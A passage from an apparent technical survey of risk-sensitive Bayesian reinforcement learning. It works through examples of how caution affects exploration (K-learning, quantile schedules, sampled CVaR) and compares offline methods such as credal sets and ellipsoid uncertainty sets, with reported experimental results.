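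Other work keeps the original objective or the original belief, but not both. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the shared whole-trajectory budget to trajectories generated by diffusion models, a type of neural network used in many image generators. *VariBASed* (2026) replaces exact belief updates with learned approximations, which removes a main obstacle to larger problems, but its planner is risk-neutral. Rigter and colleagues later turned to agents that learn from a fixed dataset.

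The largest tests use simulated robots whose physical properties vary from task to task. The methods tested train on the tasks where the robot does worst, so their CVaR is taken over tasks and mostly averages out chance. In *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026), the return in the worst tenth of tasks on a simulated moon lander was over 40% better than with ordinary training. Caution can also lower the average return less in these tests than in the betting game. In one test in *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025), a simulated runner of varying mass did over 9% better in the worst 5% of tasks than with ordinary training, and its average return was about 10% higher than that of an earlier risk-averse method.

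## How risk preference changes exploration

An action that an agent has rarely tried has an uncertain value, and trying it reduces that uncertainty. A risk-averse agent penalizes uncertainty, so it assigns lower values to the actions it would learn the most from. How much learning it gives up depends on β and on whether it accounts for the later benefit of that learning when it plans.

### Ten episodes with SAFE and UNKNOWN

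Suppose the agent chooses between SAFE and UNKNOWN in ten successive episodes, and the same model holds throughout. As before, SAFE returns 5 and UNKNOWN returns 12 or 0, depending on which of two equally likely models is true. The agent can therefore learn which model is true by trying UNKNOWN once.

An agent that never tries UNKNOWN ends with 50. If it tries UNKNOWN first, it ends with 120 under the good model, or with 0 + 9 × 5 = 45 under the bad one, for a mean of 82.5. Applying exponential utility to the ten-episode total gives the trial a certainty equivalent of

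$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log\Big( \tfrac{1}{2} e^{120\beta} + \tfrac{1}{2} e^{45\beta} \Big)$$

At β = −0.2 the trial is worth 48.5, so the agent declines it. It gives up 32.5 in expected return to avoid a possible loss of 5. At β = −0.1 the trial is worth 51.9, and the agent goes ahead. The total-return and epistemic objectives give the same values here because the return is certain once the model is known.

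The switching point follows from the formula. At these values of β, the term for 120 is tiny compared with the term for 45, so the certainty equivalent is very close to 45 + (log 2)/|β|. This equals 50 when

$$|\beta| = \frac{\log 2}{5} \approx 0.139$$

The 5 in the denominator is the amount the agent loses if the trial fails. The 120 has dropped out, so beyond a certain point a longer future doesn't make the agent any more willing to explore:

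| Number of episodes | Agent tries UNKNOWN if \|β\| is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 0.132 |
| 10 | 0.139 |
| Unlimited | 0.139 |

An agent with β = −0.2 would refuse the trial even with a million episodes ahead of it. It would accept if it gave the bad model a probability of only 0.1, because the ten-episode threshold would then be (log 10)/5, or 0.46.

The length of the plan matters most for moderately cautious agents. An agent with β = −0.1 that plans one episode at a time values UNKNOWN at 4.3 and chooses SAFE. It learns nothing, so its belief stays the same and it chooses SAFE in every episode, ending with 50. If it had planned over ten episodes, it would have tried UNKNOWN immediately.

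A positive β has the opposite effect. Suppose SAFE returns 7 instead of 5. A risk-neutral agent that plans one episode at a time prefers SAFE to UNKNOWN, by 7 to 6, and earns 70 in total. Trying UNKNOWN once and then choosing the better action would earn 120 or 63, a mean of 91.5. With β above 0.057, an agent that plans the same way values UNKNOWN at more than 7 and tries it. Its risk-seeking utility compensates for ignoring the value of information. For small β, the adjustment to the value of UNKNOWN is about β/2 times the variance of the belief, or 18β, so model uncertainty acts as a bonus when β is positive and a penalty when β is negative.

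### Risk-seeking utility as a method of exploration

*Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) introduces K-learning, an algorithm that uses this effect. It applies exponential utility with a positive β to the agent's belief about each action's optimal Q-value, which is the expected return from taking the action and acting optimally afterwards. The resulting certainty equivalent is at least as high as the mean of that belief, and the gap is larger for actions the agent knows less about.

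These certainty equivalents are hard to compute exactly, so K-learning uses upper bounds on them, the K-values, which do satisfy a Bellman equation. If the beliefs about mean rewards are normally distributed, the equation is

$$K_h(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2 + (H-h)^2}{n(s,a)+1} + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{a'} e^{\beta K_{h+1}(s',a')}$$

Here r̄ is the expected reward under the belief, P is the transition probability averaged over the belief, H is the episode length, σ² is the prior variance of a mean reward, and n is the number of earlier trials of the action. The middle term is the exploration bonus, which has the familiar form of β/2 times a variance and shrinks as n grows. Because the equation takes a plain average over next states, the agent gets no bonus for randomness in the transitions themselves.

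The agent then picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βK). A larger β raises the bonus and makes the choice of action less random.

O'Donoghue gives two ways to set β. One is a fixed schedule under which β grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, but the number of trials in the denominator usually grows faster. O'Donoghue writes τ for 1/β and describes the agent as risk-neutral when τ approaches 0, but by the paper's formula this happens when τ becomes large. The table applies the schedule to ten slot-machine arms with σ = 1.

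| Pulls so far | β | Bonus for an arm with a tenth of the pulls | Bonus for an arm pulled once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 | 0.18 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.015 | 7.5 |

The bonus shrinks for arms the agent uses regularly and grows for arms it neglects, so the agent eventually returns to every arm.

The other way is to choose the β that gives the lowest upper bound on the expected value of the best action. This is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves efficiently. For SAFE at 5 and UNKNOWN, the bound is

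$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log\Big( e^{5\beta} + \tfrac{1}{2} e^{12\beta} + \tfrac{1}{2} \Big)$$

The agent's estimate is lowest at β = 0.31, where it equals 10.5. The true value is 8.5, the average of 12 and 5, so the agent is still too optimistic. At this β, the agent chooses UNKNOWN with probability 0.82. Its expected total over ten episodes is 81.7, less than 1 below the best possible total, although the agent never plans beyond the current episode.

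For episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, O'Donoghue proves that the regret after T steps, averaged over the prior, grows no faster than H<sup>3/2</sup>√(SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can guarantee better than √(HSAT), so the bound is within a factor of H of the best possible. The proof assumes mean rewards between 0 and 1, Dirichlet beliefs about the transitions, and that the agent never returns to a state within an episode. Making a separate copy of every state for each step satisfies the last assumption.

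### Tests of K-learning

The first tests used ten slot-machine arms, 100,000 pulls and 100 runs. When the prior was correct, Thompson sampling (the slot-machine version of posterior sampling) did best. K-learning came second, ahead of UCB, a standard method that adds a bonus without using a prior.

O'Donoghue then gave the agents a wrong prior. Half the arms had average payoffs centred on 0 and half on 3, but the prior swapped the two groups. Thompson sampling did very poorly and had not recovered by the end of the test. K-learning lost only a little and finished about level with UCB. The ranking was similar when payoffs were noisier than the agents assumed. A bonus that grows for neglected arms gives the agent a way to discover that its prior was wrong.

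The other test, DeepSea, is a square grid of H rows and H columns. The agent starts at the top left and at each step moves down one row and either left or right. Moving right carries a small penalty and sometimes fails, but the only large reward is at the bottom right. In a grid of 30 rows, an agent moving at random would have at best about a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching that reward. The table gives regret as a multiple of the lowest in each column, averaged over five runs.

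| Method | 10 rows | 30 rows |
|---|---|---|
| K-learning, optimised β | 1.85 | 1.00 |
| K-learning, scheduled β | 2.45 | 1.21 |
| Posterior sampling | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| Random action 5% of the time | 31.82 | 6.12 |
| UCBVI (optimistic) | 37.01 | 7.08 |
| UCRL2 (optimistic) | 40.86 | 6.70 |

K-learning and posterior sampling performed far better than the rest, but five runs are too few to rank the two, and O'Donoghue doesn't claim that K-learning is better overall. UCBVI and UCRL2 also favour uncertain actions, yet both had more regret than an agent that acted at random 5% of the time. O'Donoghue explains that they take a very long time to narrow their estimates. Optimism therefore helps only if it shrinks fast enough. This may also be why a positive β increased regret in the 2019 gridworld of Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, where β stayed fixed and a fall into the water carried a penalty of 10.

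A mistake in DeepSea carries a very small penalty, and the tests measure only regret. They do not measure how badly a risk-seeking agent can do in an environment where mistakes carry large penalties.

*EUBRL* argues that adding a bonus to an estimated reward can also mislead the agent when the estimate is poor. Suppose two actions have estimated rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, each based on one noisy observation. Equal bonuses leave the gap at 0.8, so the agent keeps exploring the action that happened to look good. *EUBRL* instead uses a weighted average of the estimated reward and the uncertainty, with more weight on the uncertainty when it is high. If the weight on uncertainty is 0.8 for both actions, the gap shrinks to 0.16. For long learning periods, the method's regret bound matches the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

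### Quantiles below and above one half

A quantile can play the same double role as β. In *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, Song, Wang and Zhou work out how far the value V<sub>α</sub> that their nested quantile equation gives a fixed policy is from the policy's true value V after N observed transitions. For large N,

$$\sqrt{N}\,(I - \gamma P)(V_\alpha - V) \;\approx\; \mathcal{N}\big( \gamma z_\alpha \sigma,\; \gamma^2\, \mathrm{diag}(\sigma^2) \big), \qquad \sigma^2(s) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(V(s')\big)}{f_s}$$

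P is the true transition matrix under the policy, f<sub>s</sub> is the share of observations that come from state s, and z<sub>α</sub> is again the standard normal quantile. The mean on the right-hand side is the effect of the risk attitude. It is negative for α below 1/2, zero at 1/2 and positive above it. Dividing by √N shows that the effect shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the amount of data N grows.

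Suppose two actions both lead to a next state worth 0 or 12 with equal probability, and the agent has tried one of them 400 times and the other 25 times. At α = 0.1, the agent subtracts about 0.4 from the estimated value of the familiar action and 1.5 from that of the other, so it prefers the familiar one by 1.1. At α = 0.9, it adds the same amounts and prefers the less familiar one. At α = 0.5, it is indifferent on average.

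The variance on the right-hand side comes from randomness in the data and does not depend on α. It shrinks at the same rate as the effect of the risk attitude, so neither becomes negligible relative to the other as the data grow. At α = 0.1 the agent still overestimates the value of a next state about one time in ten.

The matrix I − γP accounts for how these shifts add up over future steps. Song and colleagues show that the total is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest single shift, or 9 times at γ = 0.9.

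The theorem requires the agent to collect its data by following the policy in question and to keep visiting every state. Its guarantee that caution fades therefore covers only the actions the agent takes, not the ones it avoids, which are the ones that matter for exploration.

### A self-confirming trap

Song and colleagues construct an example in which caution never diminishes. An agent earns c per step by staying where it is. It can instead give up one step's reward to learn whether the good or the bad model is true. It may then keep earning c per step, or give up one more step's reward to move to a place that yields 1 per step forever under the good model and nothing under the bad one.

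Let γ = 0.9 and c = 0.5, and suppose the agent assigns probability 0.8 to the good model. Staying is worth 5. Looking first is worth 8.1 under the good model and 4.5 under the bad one, so its expected value is 7.38.

An agent that plans with the 20% quantile and a frozen belief never looks. It assumes that looking won't reduce its uncertainty, and at that quantile it values the move at zero. It therefore expects to keep earning 0.5 per step after looking, so it values looking at 4.5 and staying at 5. Staying gives it no new information, so it makes the same choice at every step. If the good model is true, its regret grows linearly, by 3.1 per step.

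Caution is only part of the cause of the trap. If c is 0.7, a risk-neutral agent that plans with a frozen belief, as if it will learn nothing, also gets stuck, because it assigns a value of 7 to staying and 6.48 to looking. A planner that accounts for what it will learn assigns 7.74 to looking. An agent that uses the median with a frozen belief does look, because the good model has 80% of the probability and the bad model doesn't affect the median. Agents that leave learning out of their plans need some optimism to replace it, and risk neutrality may not be enough.

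### From caution to exploration

Song and colleagues therefore change the quantile over time and set it separately for every pair of state and action. When the agent plans for the kth time, it uses

$$\alpha_k(s,a) = \max\Big\{ 1 - \delta\, \frac{n(s,a)}{\bar n}\, \frac{\log(2k)}{\sqrt{k}},\; \alpha_{\min} \Big\}$$

where n(s,a) is the number of visits to the pair, with unvisited pairs counted as 1, and n̄ is the average over all pairs. A larger δ means more caution. The agent replans at random times, every 1/(1 − γ) steps on average.

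The table shows this rule applied to the smaller of the two river problems, with 12 pairs, δ = 5, γ = 0.9 and a minimum of 0.2.

| Steps so far | Quantile for an untried action | Quantile for an action with average visits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | about 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 200 | about 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | about 0.97 | 0.20 |

The agent is cautious about every action at first, but within 200 steps it becomes optimistic about actions it has never tried. For actions with an average number of visits, the quantile would stay at 0.2 for about 29,000 steps, far longer than the 4,500-step test. This low quantile has little effect because the agent has plenty of data on those actions. In these experiments, the schedule mostly makes the agent optimistic about neglected actions and mildly cautious about the rest.

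The RiverSwim problems have 6 or 10 states in a row. The agent starts at the left end, where it can collect a reward of 0.005 per step, and a much larger reward is at the right end. Song and colleagues ran each method 100 times and compared the schedule with posterior sampling and with fixed quantiles of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

With six states, the agent at the 0.1 quantile stayed near the start and had the most regret of the fixed-quantile agents. The agent at 0.5 reached the right end more often. With ten states, all three fixed-quantile agents stayed near the start, and their regret grew almost linearly. The agent at 0.5 is close to risk-neutral, so removing caution wasn't enough to get it to the right end. The schedule had less regret than posterior sampling in both problems.

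The other environment, a variant of FrozenLake, penalizes exploration. It is a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with four holes and a reward of 1 at the goal. A shortcut drops the agent into a hole with probability 0.7 in one version and 0.9 in another. Each attempt to climb out succeeds with probability 0.2, so escaping takes five steps on average. Posterior sampling had more regret than every quantile method. It samples a single model, and sometimes draws and acts on one in which the shortcut looks safe.

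The fixed quantile of 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, and 0.1 sometimes did worse than 0.3, so the best fixed level of caution was moderate. The schedule also beat posterior sampling, and its policies generally had the highest 10% quantile of expected return under the agent's belief. Song and colleagues don't claim in the text that the schedule had lower regret than the best fixed quantile. They also didn't test a fixed quantile above 0.5, so their results can't show whether optimism has to change over time or would have worked from the start.

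In theory, the schedule's regret, averaged over the prior, grows with the square root of the number of steps. One term of the bound is proportional to δ and represents the regret added by early caution. Setting δ to 1/√(SA) keeps this term no larger than the rest, apart from logarithmic factors. That would be 0.29 in the smaller river problem and 0.125 in FrozenLake, but the experiments used 5 and 10. On FrozenLake without the shortcut, regret even fell slightly as δ rose, from 297 at δ = 5 to 288 at δ = 15. The bound describes growth over long periods and is a poor guide to choosing δ for a few thousand steps.

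The method also takes more computation. In a continuous version of FrozenLake, the schedule again had less regret than posterior sampling, but a run took 21 minutes on average, compared with 5.5 minutes for posterior sampling.

### Caution and exploration from the same samples

Posterior sampling explores because a single draw from the belief is sometimes too favourable. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou combine this randomness with CVaR over models. Their agent draws about 1/α models and applies CVaR at level α (1 − α in their notation) to the sample. If 1/α is a whole number, the agent uses the lowest sampled value at every step of the plan. At α = 1 it draws one model, and the method becomes posterior sampling.

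An agent with α at or below one half would never choose UNKNOWN over SAFE if it computed CVaR exactly, but if it estimates CVaR by sampling, it tries UNKNOWN whenever all its draws happen to be the good model. The table shows the results for the ten-episode example, with SAFE at 5.

| α | Models drawn | Chance of trying UNKNOWN within ten episodes | Expected total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.9% | 79.0 |
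| 0.5 | 2 | 94% | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 27% | 54.8 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1% | 50.2 |

Each extra draw halves the chance of a trial in any given episode, so exploration falls off very quickly as α shrinks.

Wang and Zhou first tested the method on a problem with ten arms whose payoffs depend on three observed numbers that change every round. At α = 0.5 and α = 0.2, the agent had less regret than Thompson sampling. At α = 0.1, it had the least regret after about 50,000 rounds but the most after 200,000. The strong caution at α = 0.1 helped while data were scarce, but it kept the agent choosing worse arms for longer.

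Too much exploration also did badly in this test. Wang and Zhou had to widen the agent's belief artificially to prove a regret bound, and the widened versions of both methods had far more regret than the originals. The bound grows with the square root of time, apart from logarithmic factors, but it is of little help in choosing α because it contains a constant of about 10,000 at α = 0.5 and more than 10<sup>14</sup> at α = 0.1.

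They then used FrozenLake without the shortcut and varied the probability of climbing out of a hole. The agent had to learn this probability, how slippery the ice was, and where it would restart after reaching the goal. The last column shows which α (0.5, 0.2, 0.1 or 0.01) had the least regret over 500 runs.

| Chance of climbing out per attempt | Average number of attempts | Best α |
|---|---|---|
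| 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.2 |

Caution helped more when the holes were harder to escape. When climbing out is easy, a route past a hole may be the shortest way to the goal, and the agent learns that holes are harmless after falling in once. Even with the stickiest holes, regret at α = 0.01 was only slightly lower than at α = 0.1, while each run took 253 seconds of computation, compared with 34 at α = 0.1 and 10 for posterior sampling.

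All agents with α between 0.1 and 0.5 had less regret than posterior sampling, whatever the stickiness. Part of this advantage may come from drawing more models, which makes an agent act less randomly, rather than from risk aversion. In Dimitrakakis's tests on Chain, a risk-neutral agent earned 6% more when it drew eight models instead of one. A fair test would include an agent that draws ten models and averages them. The link between stickiness and the best α is better evidence that caution helps, since less randomness alone would not obviously help more where holes are harder to leave.

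### Uncertainty about learned costs

Engineers use the same kind of parameter in process control. Li and Lee (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control*, control a simulated chemical reactor by planning a few steps ahead and adding a learned estimate of all later costs. A Gaussian process supplies this estimate μ together with its standard deviation σ, and the controller minimises the planned costs plus a term based on

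$$\mu + \kappa\sigma$$

The controller minimises cost, so a positive κ makes it cautious and a negative κ makes it explore. The sign convention for β is the opposite. Suppose the plan could end in either a familiar state, with an estimated later cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.2, or an unfamiliar one, with an estimated later cost of 11 and a standard deviation of 1.

| κ | Familiar state | Unfamiliar state | Lower cost |
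|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.6 | 14 | Familiar |
| 0 | 10 | 11 | Familiar |
| −3 | 9.4 | 8 | Unfamiliar |

The uncertainty here is in the learned costs, while the planner uses a fixed model of the reactor. A negative κ therefore leads the controller to collect data where its cost estimates are poor, which doesn't improve its model of the dynamics.

With a well-chosen κ, the method reduced squared tracking error by an average of 80.5% over five runs, compared with the same controller without the learned costs. That figure measures the whole method, so it doesn't isolate the risk coefficient's contribution. The design limits the damage exploration can do. The planner keeps the predicted states and inputs within fixed bounds whatever the value of κ, and Li and Lee discard any new policy that increases the average tracking error in simulation.

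### When caution is worth the lost exploration

The objection that risk-averse agents explore too little is strongest when a trial sacrifices little reward and the agent can go back. Song and colleagues also give an example in which the agent cannot go back after moving. Staying again earns 0.5 per step, but the alternative is now a move to a place that gives 1 per step under the good model and −1 per step under the bad one. With γ = 0.9 and a belief of 0.8 in the good model, staying is worth 5 and moving is worth 9 or −9, an average of 5.4. The next table compares this example with the earlier one, in which the agent could look first.

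| | Average gain from trying | Loss if the bad model is true |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can look first | 2.38 | 0.5 |
| Move is irreversible | 0.4 | 14 |

The probabilities and the reward for staying are the same in both cases. Refusing to look avoids a small loss but gives up much more average reward than refusing the irreversible move, which rules out a large loss and lowers the average very little. The information from an irreversible move also comes too late for the agent to use, although it could still help other agents in the same environment.

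FrozenLake lies between these extremes, since a fall wastes time but isn't final. There, moderate caution reduced regret, which is a risk-neutral measure. This is consistent with the theory that no agent can have a higher expected return under a belief than the Bayes-optimal one, because the cautious agents only had to beat posterior sampling and other approximations, which can explore too much. The environment was also fixed, not drawn from the agents' prior, so even the Bayes-optimal policy might not have been the best there. These results support caution as a correction to imperfect learning methods, but they don't show that a perfect planner would gain from it on average.

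Regret also leaves out part of what a risk-averse user wants. One loss of 14 adds as much regret as 28 losses of 0.5, but a user who chose a negative β did so because the two are not equivalent to them. A cautious agent with more regret may therefore be doing what its user asked. In the ten-episode example, though, a user with β = −0.1 would want the trial, and the agent that plans one episode at a time skips it. This is a planning mistake, which the user can correct by planning over more episodes or adding a bonus for neglected actions, without becoming less risk-averse.

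## Learning from a fixed amount of data

Over ten episodes, trying UNKNOWN once can be worthwhile because the agent can use the result in the other nine. An agent that learns from a fixed set of records gets no such result. For example, a hospital may have years of treatment records but no permission to experiment, so it must derive a policy from the records alone. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning.

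Training on a fixed set of records cannot reduce the model uncertainty they leave, and a policy that cannot change in use gains nothing from exploring. Suppose the records contain no trial of UNKNOWN and the agent must commit to one action for all ten episodes. Choosing UNKNOWN then yields a total of 120 or 0, an average of 60, compared with 82.5 for an agent that could switch to SAFE after a bad first episode. At β = −0.1, the certainty equivalent of always choosing UNKNOWN is 6.9, so an agent that would have tried UNKNOWN once if it could switch now chooses SAFE, for a certain total of 50. Caution no longer means giving up useful information, unless the policy keeps updating its belief in use, as in a Bayes-adaptive MDP.

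Even a risk-neutral agent has a reason to be careful with fixed data. As Rigter explains, an agent that learns a model from the data and then optimises a policy inside it tends to exploit regions that the data do not cover, where the model is inaccurate. An error that makes an action look bad at worst causes the agent to miss an opportunity, but if an error makes an action look good, the agent keeps choosing it and no new data arrive to correct the mistake.

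### A shortcut with an unknown crash rate

Löhr and colleagues isolate this problem with the driving experiment in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*. On the smaller of their two maps, a car loses 1 per step and receives 40 at the goal. The direct road takes 8 steps and passes through three hazard cells, each with a crash probability of 0.1. If the car crashes, it loses 8 instead of 1 for that step and the drive ends. The chance of a crash is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, and the expected return is 20.4. A 26-step detour always returns 14.

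The car plans from records of past drives. Ordinary cells have 1,000 records each, all without a crash, and each hazard cell has k records. Löhr and colleagues compare three agents:

- The risk-neutral agent uses the recorded crash rate of each cell as if it were the true one and maximises the expected return.
- The point-estimate agent uses the same crash rates but maximises CVaR at level 0.1, the average of the worst tenth of drives.
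- The set-based agent also looks at the worst tenth of drives, but under the least favourable crash rates that the records leave plausible.

An agent given the true crash rate would take the detour if it maximized CVaR, here the average return over the worst tenth of outcomes. The direct road returns 32 on arrival and about −11 after a crash, and because the chance of crashing is 27%, the worst tenth consists entirely of crashes. The direct road has the better CVaR only if the total crash probability is below about 4%, or 1.4% per cell.

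The point-estimate agent misjudges the direct road when the records contain no crash. Its estimated crash rate is then 0/k = 0, whether k is 1 or 50, so it expects a certain 32 from that road. Making the agent more risk-averse cannot help, because its estimated model contains no risk to penalise.

The set-based agent keeps every crash rate that explains the records reasonably well. Suppose a hazard cell has eight records and no crash. If the true rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)⁸. This is highest at p = 0, where it equals 1. Löhr and colleagues keep every p whose probability is at least 0.15 times the highest, so

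$$(1-p)^8 \ge 0.15 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \le 1 - 0.15^{1/8} \approx 0.21$$

The plausible interval runs from 0 to 0.21. The table gives the interval for other values of k, computed by the same rule, and the probability of a clean record when the true rate is 0.1.

| Records per hazard cell, k | Highest plausible crash rate if none crashed | Crash chance over three such cells | Probability that three given cells have no recorded crash |
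|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 99.7% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 76% | 28% |
| 8 | 0.21 | 51% | 8% |
| 20 | 0.09 | 25% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 0.04 | 11% | almost 0 |

Even after 50 crash-free records per cell, a crash chance of 11% remains plausible, which is enough for the worst tenth of drives to all end in crashes. The point-estimate agent is in danger mainly at small k, where crash-free records are common. It can also weave between the two columns of hazard cells to avoid a cell with a recorded crash.

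The results match this reasoning. Löhr and colleagues drew 150 datasets for each of eleven values of k from 1 to 50 and drove each planned route 1,000 times. The set-based agent never crashed. The point-estimate agent drove into the hazard when k was small and stopped doing so once the records contained enough crashes. The risk-neutral agent crashed in 27% of drives and averaged 19.1, slightly less than the direct road offers, because recorded crashes sometimes led it to plan a longer route through a fourth hazard cell.

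On the larger map, a belt of 329 hazard cells blocks the shortcut. Each cell has a crash rate of 1.2%, and a crossing takes twelve cells, which gives the 13.5% crash risk in the results mentioned earlier.

| Records per hazard cell, k | Expected share of hazard cells with no recorded crash | Risk-neutral agent | Point-estimate agent | Set-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 67 | 99% to 45% | Shortcut | Shortcut | Detour |
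| 90 | 34% | Shortcut | Shortcut in 73% of datasets | Detour |
| 167 to 400 | 13% to 1% | Shortcut | Detour | Detour |

At k = 67, more than half the hazard cells have a recorded crash, yet the point-estimate agent still crosses the belt every time. The belt is wide and the car can move diagonally, so the agent can find a path through cells that happen to have no recorded crashes. Planning therefore selects cells that look safer in the data than they are.

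Löhr and colleagues describe their method as "sacrificing little in expected performance". That fits the larger map, where the detour returns 164, 3% less than the shortcut's average of 169.4. On the smaller map, the detour returns 31% less than the shortcut's average. An agent that knew the true crash rates and maximised the same CVaR would have the same loss, so the loss comes from aversion to chance rather than from the set of plausible rates.

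The set would reduce the return if the hazard cells were harmless, a case the experiment leaves out. Their records would show no harm in that case too, so the set-based agent would take the detour on every drive, for a return of 14 instead of 32, and would never learn that the cells are harmless.

The method also needs plenty of data on the safe route. With 1,000 crash-free records per cell, the plausible crash rate in each ordinary cell is still as high as 0.19%, or 4.6% over the 25 cells of the detour. With only 100 records per cell, the total would be 38%, and the same rule would send the car through the hazard, because crashes late in a long detour are the worst outcomes of all.

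A triage simulation in the same paper gives a one-step example. The agent sends patients home, treats them for flu or admits them to intensive care, and its training data contain only about six cases of an atypical form of sepsis. Compared with a risk-neutral classifier, the set-based agent lowered the CVaR of the cost from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the mean cost from 1.63 to 1.97. Applying the risk-averse rule to point estimates roughly tripled the mean cost because it put nearly everyone in intensive care. With 30 atypical cases in the data, the method of Löhr and colleagues lost its advantage, with a CVaR of 6.49 against 6.36 for a rival way of building the set.

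### Penalties for unfamiliar states

Earlier offline methods mostly subtracted a penalty where data were scarce. In *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, Radic Webster and Flach (2021) trained several neural-network models of cart-pole on random data, after deleting every transition in which the pole leaned more than 6° to one side. Their planner scored a sequence of actions by its predicted reward minus a weight times the spread of the models' predictions. Over three runs, the penalty reduced both the reward and the time the pole spent in the range of angles missing from the data.

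The experiment shows that such a penalty can steer an agent back to familiar states, though with a drawback. It doesn't show that the benefit outweighs the drawback, because a pole leaning to one side is no more dangerous than one leaning to the other. The penalty also includes some randomness in the next state, as Radic Webster and Flach acknowledge, because each model predicts a distribution of next states.

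Rigter tried two other approaches in the 2022 thesis. RAMBO trains the learned model as an adversary, so that it makes pessimistic predictions for actions outside the data. "One Risk to Rule Them All" uses risk-averse optimisation instead of a separate penalty. Actions with little data have uncertain outcomes, so a risk measure that covers both chance and model uncertainty already discourages them. This second approach extends the idea behind the 2021 tree search to neural networks and fixed data.

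### Sets of value estimates

SAC-N, a common offline method, trains N neural networks to estimate the expected return of each action, without modeling the dynamics. It then uses the lowest of the N estimates for each action separately. In *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chenreddy and Delage (2026) argue that treating the actions separately throws away information about how their estimates vary together.

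Suppose one network estimates the returns of UNKNOWN and MIRROR as 12 and 0, and another estimates them as 0 and 12. SAC-N takes the lowest estimate for each action, so it values a coin toss between the two at 0, although the coin toss is worth 6 under both networks' estimates. Chenreddy and Delage instead consider the actions' returns jointly and allow only combinations that the networks' estimates support. One version allows any weighted average of the networks' estimates (their convex hull), which values the coin toss at 6. Another fits an ellipsoid around 90% of the estimates, so the value of a policy is its mean estimate minus a multiple of the standard deviation across networks.

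All versions take a new worst case at every step, so pessimism accumulates as it does under a nested risk measure. They penalise disagreement about expected returns, which makes them averse to model uncertainty but largely neutral towards randomness in outcomes.

To test these methods, Chenreddy and Delage varied the size of the dataset and the risk attitude of the policy that collected it. In a machine-replacement problem, for example, a cautious operator replaces machines early, so the dataset contains little information about old machines. Each score in the table is an average over risk-seeking, risk-neutral and risk-averse collecting policies. In the first two tasks, a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100. In the other two, 100 is the score of a reference policy from risk-neutral training, so a learner can score above 100.

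| Task and amount of data | Lowest estimate per action (SAC-N) | Convex hull | Ellipsoid, 90% | Collecting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement, 10 records per state | 84 | 86 | 90 | 93 |
| Machine replacement, 100 per state | 97 | 96 | 95 | 93 |
| RiverSwim, 10 per state | 47 | 58 | 60 | 5 |
| RiverSwim, 100 per state | 96 | 97 | 98 | 5 |
| CartPole, 1,000 records | 76 | 74 | 79 | 90 |
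| CartPole, 10,000 records | 96 | 98 | 100 | 90 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 records | 69 | 74 | 97 | 89 |
| LunarLander, 10,000 records | 93 | 99 | 101 | 89 |

The shape of the uncertainty set matters most when data are scarce, especially in LunarLander. The text reports gains of up to 75% on the first two tasks with small datasets, but the largest gap between average scores is 60 against 47, a gain of 28%. An ellipsoid around all the estimates did slightly worse than one around 90% of them, so some of the original pessimism was excessive. With the smallest datasets in machine replacement and CartPole, every learner scored below the policy that had collected the data, so copying that policy would have been better.

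The collecting policy's attitude to risk had a much smaller effect. Averaged over dataset sizes, the 90% ellipsoid scored 95 with data from the risk-seeking policy and 92 with data from the risk-averse policy in CartPole, and 87 and 84 in RiverSwim. In machine replacement, data from the risk-averse policy were slightly better, by 94 to 93. One reason the differences were small may be that every collecting policy chose a random action 10% of the time, so even a cautious policy produced some data on the actions it avoided. Records from a real operator who never tries an action contain no data on that action, however long they are.

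Chenreddy and Delage also tested their approach on five Atari games, using a single network that produces the ellipsoid directly. It ranked among the top three methods in every game.

### Averaging over models instead

That table compares only pessimistic learners. The alternative is to average over the models consistent with the data, without adding a penalty. The title of *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes such an approach. The theoretical case for averaging is strong because, if the agent's belief is sound, it leads to the risk-neutral optimum, and pessimism can only lower the expected return.

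Averaging also corrects the overconfidence that pessimism is meant to prevent. Suppose an action pays 12 or 0 with an unknown probability of winning, and every probability is equally likely at first. The data contain one trial, a win. The table compares three ways of valuing the action and shows the average return from the choice each one leads to, when SAFE returns 9 and when it returns 5.

| Method | Value of the action | Average return, SAFE = 9 | Average return, SAFE = 5 |
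|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Average over the belief | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 5% quantile of the belief | 2.7 | 9 | 5 |

After one win in one trial, the action wins two times in three on average, so its expected value is 8. An agent that uses the point estimate overrates the action and chooses it over a SAFE worth 9. A pessimistic agent correctly chooses SAFE in that case, but also chooses it when SAFE is worth only 5. An agent that averages over the possible win probabilities chooses correctly in both cases.

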